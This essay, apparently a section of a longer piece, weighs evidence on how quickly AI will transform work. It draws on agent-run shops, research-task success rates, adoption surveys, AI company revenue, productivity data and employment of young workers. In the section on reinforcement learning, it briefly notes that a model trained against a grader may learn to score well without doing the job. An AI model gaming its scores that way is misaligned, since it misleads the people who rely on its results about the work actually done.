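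Andon Labs' agents have been surprisingly good at hiring people. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive and other agents under it that handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries. When the company's café in Stockholm needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. A few years ago most people would have expected hiring to be among the last things a computer could do by itself.

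Stock control, which sounds easier, went badly. In San Francisco, Luna made large unnecessary orders and got the staff schedules wrong. Willison (2026) reports that in Stockholm the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

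Anyone standing in the café could have seen that it had no stove. Nobody had written this down for Mona because a human manager wouldn't need to be told. A job depends on many facts like this, and a moderate can reasonably say that tests leave them out. But a list of equipment or a camera would easily fix this mistake, and both stories come from the first weeks of the businesses. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. A year of accounts would be much better evidence of whether AI can manage a shop than the story about the eggs.

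### What happens to the trend on real research tasks

Shop work is very different from AI research, the work on which the rapid-transition forecasts depend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how well the company's agents do on tasks its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

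| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, the agents' 50% horizon on this work is between two and three hours. METR's best figure for public models is 27 hours, about ten times as long. In an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. That announcement and the two-to-three-hour estimate can both be true, because an agent may finish some three-day tasks and still need human help on most tasks that take an afternoon.

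Someone on the rapid side can answer that a tenfold gap isn't large when horizons grow tenfold in a year. On this view, agents will do as well on real research tasks in late 2027 as they do now on METR's tasks. This argument works only if the horizon on real tasks is growing as quickly, and the table gives some support for that. In October agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have roughly quadrupled in that time.

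In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) reaches a much more skeptical conclusion by looking at the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success. He used data from OpenAI and Google, which Faisal reports as giving horizons of about 16 and nine minutes respectively. Estimates extrapolated from METR's graph for similar models are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, the gap is widening, so performance on real work doesn't simply lag by a year.

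Naam's comparison has some weaknesses. He derives the models' long horizons from a general index of capabilities, not from METR's measurements of these models. A researcher may also ask an agent for something impossible, which a test designer tries not to do. And people tend to hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

The 80% horizon is as short as 16 minutes partly because OpenAI's success rate changes slowly with task length. It falls only from 46% to 35% when the tasks double in length, so tasks have to be very short before it reaches 80%. Length therefore explains only part of why agents fail on real work, and the kind of work seems to matter more. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing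 inference code, the software that runs a finished model. An agent with a 16-minute horizon at 80% can still do a day's work on the right kind of task, but it can't be left alone to handle whatever comes up, as an employee can.

### Why reliability matters more in a job than in a test

Suppose closing the monthly accounts takes ten steps, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If an AI model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it closes the accounts correctly in about 60% of months. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it succeeds in about 90% of months. A gain of four percentage points on a test of single steps would therefore cut failures in the whole job by about three quarters.

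*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, separates an agent's average accuracy from its reliability, meaning whether it behaves the same way each time, handles small changes in the task, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm when it fails. Among the models tested, those that reason before answering were generally more reliable than the others, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

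One cause was inconsistent planning. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but carry them out in different orders. This is sometimes harmless, but it can cause problems, as when an agent pays an invoice before checking whether the goods arrived. The paper concludes that making models more capable may not be enough to make agents dependable, and that developers may have to work on reliability separately.

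The models in the study date from early 2026 or before, so the size of the gap may have changed. One part of reliability was already improving, as the newest models were generally better at estimating how likely they were to be right. An agent that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can check with the accountant before it pays an invoice, which makes it much more useful to a company. The company would still need the accountant, though, which is roughly what Evans expects.

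### Why models are best at work that a computer can check

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. This works well when scoring is quick and accurate and uses few resources. For example, a program can test a piece of code thousands of times in an afternoon.

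A shop can't provide that kind of feedback. Andon Market's profits will take months to appear, and they will depend on the weather and the neighbourhood as well as on Luna's decisions. If the shop loses money, it will be hard to tell which of those thousands of decisions to discourage. Developers can build simulated shops or have another model grade the work. But a model trained in a simulation learns how simulated customers behave, which may not match how real ones do. Training against a grader may teach a model to get high scores without doing the job well.

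Some evidence suggests that progress has been uneven in the way this explanation predicts. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Some skill does carry over. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons differed a lot between fields. Models have also improved at designing new tests of AI, the judgement task on which METR's staff found none of the models' work useful. Newsroom America reports that METR placed the best models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now places newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". However, METR has only a few such tasks without an automatic score, too few to fit a reliable trend yet.

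The mathematical proofs of 2026 show how much models can do when their work can be checked. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It failed, but Anthropic reported that it had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge followed in November. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that a computer can check every step.

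Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that an internal OpenAI model settled another of the Millennium Prize problems in September by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize question allows outside forces to push the fluid, but only smooth and well-behaved ones. Mathematicians had found it hard to produce a breakdown under those conditions.

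These results rule out the claims that AI only recombines familiar solutions and that it can't sustain a long, original argument. This supports the rapid-transition view, because original ideas are one of the things AI research needs.

But mathematicians had already stated both problems exactly and agreed on what would count as a solution. A model can also fail at a proof a thousand times, using only some computing time, and still be recognized for the one attempt that works. A shop manager who placed a thousand bad orders before a good one would go out of business. AI research falls somewhere between the two. Researchers can measure whether an experiment worked, but they have to choose which experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, and a bad choice can waste weeks of an expensive training run.

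### What would change each side's mind

A moderate should concede this point if agents succeed at work that nobody has simplified for them first. For example, by the end of 2027 agents might complete 80% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them, including those on the inference code. METR might start using tests that models had designed. Andon Market might make a profit for a full year without the staff having to fix problems caused by Luna's orders. Any one of these would surprise someone who thinks tests leave out the hard part of a job, and two or three together would be very hard to explain away. The moderate could still argue that companies would be slow to adopt such agents, but no longer that the agents couldn't do the work.

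People on the rapid side should concede if the two kinds of evidence keep diverging, for example if METR's horizon reaches 200 or 300 hours on schedule while agents still need help with most of the tasks in OpenAI's table. Naam thinks the evidence is already diverging. Four months of data at one level of success is too little to settle the question, but another year of the same pattern would mean that the time-horizon graph was a poor guide to jobs.

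OpenAI's table is a fairer test of Lifland and colleagues' prediction than a failed café would be. They forecast that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, which wouldn't require it to know what equipment a kitchen has. AI can also speed up research before it can do a researcher's whole job, as METR estimated it was doing at Anthropic. To replace the researchers, an AI would have to finish nearly all of the day-long tasks that a capable researcher could. In October, OpenAI's agents finished about a third of the tasks in the longer band by themselves.

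## How quickly people and firms are taking up AI

Most people who use AI ask a chatbot an occasional question, unlike the OpenAI researchers who hand an agent half a day's work. Both camps can find support in the adoption figures. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by May 2026, three and a half years after its launch, which sounds like a rapid transition. Evans cites the same number on a slide but adds that only 5% of those users pay, which supports the moderate view.

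Adoption can mean that people have tried AI, use it every day, or have reorganised their work around it. Suppose an accountant at a small company asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule one afternoon in March. By summer she checks every awkward invoice with it. The following year the company gives a model access to its bank records, closes its books weekly and stops paying an outside bookkeeper. From March onwards, the company could answer yes to a survey that asks whether it uses AI, but only the last step changes how the company works.

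### How many businesses use AI at all

The US Census Bureau has the most representative figures for American businesses. Every two weeks it sends a survey to 200,000 of them, from a panel of 1.2 million, and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the latest results 25.0% had used AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. The share using AI was 19.8% in early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

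Measured adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which leaves out uses such as an office manager drafting emails. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that about 12% of companies with 250 or more employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Much of this increase came from the change in wording. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with an explanation that this was previously called AI. Goldman Sachs's latest reading rose by only 0.4 points, so there is no sign yet that the new name has greatly changed the answers.

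The Census figure also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. This explains some of the gap between firms and individuals in AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that 18% of firms and 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to employees using chatbots without their employers' knowledge.

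Higher figures for business adoption usually cover a different group of businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) put the share of "all businesses" paying for AI in September at more than half. That matches the 55.9% that Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports from an index by Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The index covers Ramp's own customers, who may well be keener on new software than the average business. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

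The Census trend gives some support to the rapid-transition view. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption in the first half of 2025 matched what firms had predicted six months earlier. Adoption is now 2.3 percentage points above their prediction, so firms have started to underestimate how soon they will use AI. But the rise of about five points in seven months is still slow compared with the improvement in AI capabilities. At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029, and many of them would be using it very little.

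### How many people use it every day

The polling firm Gallup asks a random sample of American employees how often they use AI at work. Kemp reports the August 2025 results, from about 23,000 employees, in *AI Use at Work Rises* and the February 2026 results in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| Share of US employees using AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
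| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Five in six employees still don't use AI daily, which supports the moderate view. But daily use grew by 60% in a year, while the share of employees using AI at all grew by less than a fifth. Among people who used AI at work, the share using it every day rose from about 22% in August 2025 to about 30% a year later. This growth in how often people use AI fits the expectation of large effects. Daily use also varies by industry, from 44% of employees in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services to between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries Gallup tracks.

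Evans calls consumer use of AI "a mile wide and an inch deep". He bases this partly on the yearly summaries OpenAI gave its users, which suggest that at least 80% of users sent ChatGPT fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of under three a day. In a February 2026 essay that Willison quotes, Evans argues that if people use something only a couple of times a week and can't think what to do with it on an average day, "it hasn't changed their life".

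Evans's point about payment is weaker than his point about frequency, because hardly anyone pays for search engines either, and they still changed how people shop and study. The low message counts are harder to dismiss, although they come from 2025, mostly before coding agents became popular. They will also become a worse measure of use as agents improve. Someone who sends one message a day asking an agent to spend three hours on a report uses AI more than someone who sends ten asking for synonyms.

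The number of light users keeps growing. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 65% of American adults said they had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Only 18% said that AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, but another 45% expected it to within five years, though people's guesses about their own habits are weak forecasts. The 18% is more useful because it is close to Gallup's figure for daily use at work, and it suggests that about a sixth of Americans are heavy users.

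### How many have reorganised their work

Reorganisation is harder to measure because there is no obvious moment when it has happened. In May 2026 Gallup asked employees whose organisations had brought in AI whether it had transformed how work got done there, and 14% strongly agreed. About half of employees work in such organisations, so those who strongly agreed make up roughly 7% of the whole workforce. Strong agreement is a demanding test, and an employee in one department may not know what has changed in another. But 65% of the same group said AI had helped their productivity, so most of them had noticed a benefit without seeing their workplace change much.

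For McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June, most of them executives or senior managers. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. That is far above the Census figure, mainly because more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and the question wasn't limited to AI use within a two-week period. The share who said AI was spreading across the whole organisation, beyond experiments and pilots, rose from 38% to 44% in a year.

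Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents said that AI had added anything to operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Their answers about workflows help to explain this. Among the 6% who credited AI with significant value and at least 5% of profit, nearly three-quarters said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Overall, a little over a quarter of respondents at organisations using AI reported such a redesign.

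The flat 37% is the moderates' favourite number in this survey, but it deserves some caution. Respondents had to estimate what profits would have been without AI, which few companies can calculate. Profits can also stay flat while work changes a great deal. If every accountancy firm halves the hours an audit takes and then competes on price, clients benefit and the firms report no gain. The survey also took place only about six months after coding agents took off, which left little time for their effects to reach companies' annual accounts. The figure is therefore decent evidence that few companies have yet profited from AI, but much weaker evidence that the rest haven't changed how they work.

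### Is AI spreading faster than the PC and the internet did?

By the simplest comparison, AI is spreading much faster than personal computers or the internet did. The Census Bureau found that about 8% of American homes had a computer in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, and about 23% had one in 1993. About 18% of homes had internet access in 1997, and just over 40% did in 2000. Three and a half years after ChatGPT launched, Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week.

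Early users of PCs and the internet had to spend much more than people trying ChatGPT. IBM's first PC cost at least $1,565 in 1981, which is more than $5,000 in today's money, and anyone who wanted the internet at home in 1997 needed a computer, a modem and usually a monthly subscription. Anyone with a phone can try ChatGPT for free, so AI adoption figures include people with only a slight interest in it, who would probably not have bought an early PC. The 5% of ChatGPT users who pay might be a better match for early PC owners, though this comparison is too harsh on AI, since plenty of families in 1984 would have used a free computer if one had been available.

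Use at work is a fairer comparison, because in most offices the employer buys the equipment and staff either use it or don't. The economist Alan Krueger found that about 25% of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and about 37% in 1989. Gallup's figure for employees who use AI at least a few times a week, 32%, falls between the two. Many computer users in 1984 were on mainframe terminals, which companies had been installing for years, so Krueger's figures overstate how quickly the PC itself spread. AI is therefore ahead of the PC at the same age, but its lead in regular use at work is much smaller than one would expect from the 900 million weekly users.

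People already own the devices they need to use AI, which gives it a lasting advantage. A PC owner in 1988 had to buy a new machine to get a faster one, whereas an accountant today may find a better model in the app she already uses soon after a lab releases it. This speeds up her own use of AI, but not the company-wide changes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to determine how quickly AI has an impact.

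### What the AI companies' revenue shows

Customer spending is better evidence for the rapid view. A company might tell the Census Bureau that it uses AI because one employee tried it, but it won't pay a large monthly bill for that. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

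MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) adds that most of this came from charges for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and much less from subscriptions. This makes the figure more convincing as evidence of use, because customers who pay by the token are charged only when they use the model, while a forgotten subscription still brings in money. Computing prices also suggest strong demand. Wiblin noted in July that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December, even though far better chips were available and the world's total supply was tripling each year.

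Revenue measures how much customers use AI, though, and is a poor guide to how many customers there are. A programmer who leaves several agents running overnight may use more tokens than a whole floor of office workers using a chatbot to edit their emails. Total spending can therefore grow twelvefold in a year while most offices change little, and the surveys suggest something like this has happened.

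It is also easy to get carried away by a few months of such growth. Anthropic's filing gives a good example. Its revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, which means that it multiplied by 2.44. Four quarters in a row at that rate would multiply it by

2.44 × 2.44 × 2.44 × 2.44 ≈ 35.

In the third quarter revenue grew by about 47%. Four quarters at that rate would give

1.47 × 1.47 × 1.47 × 1.47 ≈ 4.7.

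Someone who extended Anthropic's revenue trend in July would have forecast revenue of about $410 billion for the second quarter of 2027, but by October the same method would have given about $54 billion. Nothing dramatic had happened to the company in those three months, and it was still growing extremely fast. The forecasts differ so much because converting quarterly growth to a yearly rate raises the growth factor to the fourth power, which also magnifies anything unusual about the quarter.

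Wiblin gave an even more extreme example in July. Anthropic's revenue in May was equivalent to $47 billion a year, and over the previous three months it had grown at a rate that would multiply it by 116 in a year. He pointed out that if revenue kept growing at the slightly slower rate of the previous five and a half months, it would equal the world's current GDP in early 2028. He meant this as a warning against naive extrapolation, and he was right. At the 116-fold rate, revenue would have reached about $154 billion a year by August, but the actual figure for the third quarter works out at $68 billion a year.

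Anthropic's growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. It added about $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, but without them growth would still have been only about 52%. A shortage of computing power may explain more of the slowdown, since the company was paying high prices for short-term capacity. On the customer side, about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had held back their use of AI, which is a different obstacle from the committees and budgets that Evans describes.

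The 47% isn't a reliable guide to next year either, because one weak quarter can mislead a forecaster just as a strong one can. The twelvefold rise over the whole year is a better starting point because it includes both, but it covers only one year at one company. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it doesn't expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. Such warnings are standard in prospectuses, but arithmetic supports this one, since another three years of twelvefold growth would take Anthropic's revenue past the output of the world economy.

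### Does software development lead other work?

Much of what companies spend on AI goes on writing software. Evans's slide of spending by use puts coding first, ahead of legal work, customer support and medical administration. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had moved coding agents beyond pilots, rising to 31% at larger companies. More than 60% of computing and publishing businesses told the Census Bureau that they use AI.

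Coding agents are also changing what companies buy. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it with these tools. This slightly weakens Evans's argument, because a company that builds its own tool skips the 18-month sale in his timetable. But a single small feature counts the same as an accounting system in this question, so the result doesn't show that companies are replacing the software they depend on.

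If coding is just the first kind of work to see rapid AI adoption, slow adoption elsewhere doesn't support the moderate view. Wiblin's explanation of why agents took off in late 2025 supports this possibility. He thinks models improved steadily until mistakes at each step became so rare that handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it. Programmers mostly ignore an agent that fails at half its tasks, because it wastes more time than it saves, but one that fails at only a tenth is worth using all day. On this account, steady progress in capability produces a sudden jump in use. Lawyers or accountants could see their own jump a year or two from now, and surveys taken beforehand would give little warning of it.

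There are also good reasons to think coding is different. Code is quick to check, and a programmer can easily restore the previous version if a new one fails, whereas an accountant whose model pays the wrong supplier has to ask for the money back. Programmers are used to changing their tools, and most of their work is already text on a computer. Wiblin says the AI companies have also put more effort into coding than into any other skill, partly because programmers are well paid and partly because the companies want to automate their own research.

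Even in the technology industry, 56% of employees don't use AI every day. Many of them work in sales, support or personnel, but they have easy access to AI tools and to colleagues who could teach them. If deep use spread easily from programmers to the people around them, it should have spread further in these companies by now.

Differences between industries suggest that AI use in coding is an early sign of what will happen in some kinds of work but not others. After technology, daily use of AI is highest in finance and professional services, where people also work mainly with documents and figures and can often check results quickly. If daily use in finance rose by six percentage points a year, as it has across the workforce, it would reach today's level in technology in early 2029. A jump like the one in coding would get it there at least a year sooner. Retail is far behind, with about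 14% of businesses telling the Census Bureau in May that they used AI and only about 17% expecting to be using it six months later.

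## What productivity, growth and employment data show

If AI lets people get more done, labour productivity (output per hour of work) should eventually rise. Moderates expect it to rise slowly because most firms haven't yet reorganised around AI, so they think national figures for the late 2020s should look fairly ordinary. People who expect a rapid transition don't expect much from the 2026 figures either, since AI that could run an office by itself doesn't exist yet. They expect growth to rise above its historical range a few years after such AI is built, or around 2030 on the boldest forecasts.

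American GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* At that rate the economy doubles in 23 years. Doubling in 15 would require growth of about 4.7% a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, which would double the economy in under three years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts such forecasts with a paper by two leading growth economists, which suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040.

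### Multiplying tasks by savings

The best-known low estimate is in Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It uses a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the American economy. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains that he combined this with an estimate that only 23% of those tasks would be profitable to automate, which leaves 4.6% of all work. Early experiments with call-centre staff and writers suggested a labour saving of 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of such tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%, and Acemoglu's published figure was no more than 0.66% over ten years.

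The experiments behind that 27% used models that are now several generations old, so the estimate is mostly of historical interest. The formula is still useful, but its result depends almost entirely on the inputs. The economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) went further, estimating a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. It multiplied the share of tasks affected (19.9%) by the productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and the labour share (57%). This assumes that firms automate every task AI could help with. It also seems to treat the 175.1% gain in output per hour as a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 36% of the time for each task, so the saving is 64%. Using that figure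 reduces the ten-year gain to about 7%.

| Case | Tasks affected | Labour saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| All exposed tasks, larger saving | 19.9% | 64% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Half of all tasks, very large saving | 50% | 80% | 23% | 2.1% |

The last row is a hypothetical case that few moderates would accept. Even in that case, growth would rise only from about 3% to 5% a year, enough to double the economy in about fourteen years.

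### Why economists disagree about faster growth

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. The paper's formula calculates firms' one-time savings on a fixed list of tasks. It can account for a model that reconciles a ledger faster, but not for AI workers that a company can copy as often as it likes, or for AI that speeds up the invention of better technology.

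*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that a research loop accelerates itself only if a 1% improvement in technology raises the amount of new technology that researchers produce each year by more than 1%. Acemoglu's formula can't produce that acceleration, whatever numbers go into it.

The main reply is that the slowest tasks hold back overall productivity. Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that today's desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the comparison and raises the question of whether anyone told about those computers in 1970 would have predicted another half-century of 2% growth.

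Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. GDP is then multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Here s is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks, and σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one kind of work for another. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software raises GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, making all cognitive work infinitely productive raises GDP by just under a fifth. The gain is limited because a country with unlimited accounts and contracts would still need people to rewire buildings and look after patients.

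The gain from automating cognitive work is 50% when σ is 0.5 and almost 240% when σ is 0.75. Both figures assume that AI never learns any further tasks. When Jones and Tonetti let automation continue, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation follows the pattern of American business since 1950. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

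Bayesian Investor read a version of the paper in which the fast case reached 13% by 2040, and still thinks that case automates work too late. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with recent work by Davidson and colleagues, who find that explosive growth is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti make a strong case that AI limited to software, or even to all desk work, wouldn't produce explosive growth by itself. But their historical estimate gives some support to the rapid-transition view. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The figure is rough because they dated the automation of tasks by asking ChatGPT,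 which they call a "heroic measurement". If it is even roughly right, growth depends mostly on how quickly machines take over new tasks, which is what the two camps disagree about.

### American output and pay in late 2026

Output per hour in American nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. It was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower.

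The 4.9% is less impressive than it sounds because it is an annualized rate, and productivity rose by about 1.2% in the three months. That was about half of the whole year's gain, so productivity had been growing at only about 1.6% a year in the previous three quarters.

The 2.4% is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The current cycle began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, so the difference can't simply be credited to AI. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year.

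Current use of AI would be hard to see in these figures even if it worked well. About 16% of American employees use AI every day. If each of them got 10% more done and nobody else gained anything, output per hour would be 1.6% higher than without AI, and that gain would have built up over several years. The data are consistent with AI adding half a point a year to productivity growth, or almost nothing. Acemoglu's estimate is even harder to check, since the revision from 2.1% to 2.4% is more than four times the yearly gain he predicted.

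GDP looks stronger. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives an annual rate not far below the 4.7% that would double the economy in fifteen years. But the figure again covers only one quarter, and Axios reports that the government revised it upwards because of consumer spending and business investment in building AI capacity.

Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone benefits from the AI they run. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in Ohio, including $6 billion on imported chips. Statisticians add $10 billion to investment and subtract $6 billion for imports, so GDP is $4 billion higher that year. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, the second one adds nothing to growth, because investment hasn't risen. If the company then stops building, the fall in investment lowers growth.

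The effect of using AI would last longer than the boost from construction. An accountancy firm that serves a fifth more clients with the same staff will keep doing so after construction in Ohio ends. Output per hour is a better measure of this effect than GDP, but a boom in an industry with high output per worker can also raise the national average, even if productivity in every other industry stays the same. The strong third quarter is therefore good evidence that the investment boom is large, but weak evidence that AI's customers are becoming more productive.

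Workers have received little of the recent gain. Real hourly pay, including benefits, rose by 0.7% over the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts workers' share of business output at 52.7%, the lowest since its series began in 1947. On a different measure, covering the whole economy, employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year with this share below half since records began in 1929.

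Machines replacing people would reduce labor's share of income, but that share began falling too early for AI to be the main cause. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of business income going to owners of capital rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, when few firms had made much use of language models. AI may be adding to the decline in labor's share now, but the totals can't show how much.

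### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show changes that don't appear in national totals. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

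The change came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and dismissals and departures didn't increase. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass displacement.

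According to Fortune (2026), critics objected as soon as the first version came out in August 2025. One objection was that higher interest rates had caused the fall in hiring. In a February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring in exposed jobs fell so much more than elsewhere. Their August data support this, because the gap hardly changes when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

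Education is a bigger problem for this finding. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to about 9 points. With all the main adjustments it is 8, which could easily be due to chance. The job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may be best at the formal knowledge that people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

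Employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the recent gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

AI is probably responsible for some of the shortfall, since the gap has kept widening and appears where AI replaces tasks. A moderate can accept this explanation, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and a firm can decide not to replace two trainees without changing much else. If the rapid view is right, the gap should soon spread to older workers. Among those aged 26 to 30, it was about 5 points by June, though that too could be chance.

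### Call centres

Customer service should be one of the easier jobs to automate, because much of it is typed or spoken answers to familiar questions. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call center employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who changed jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

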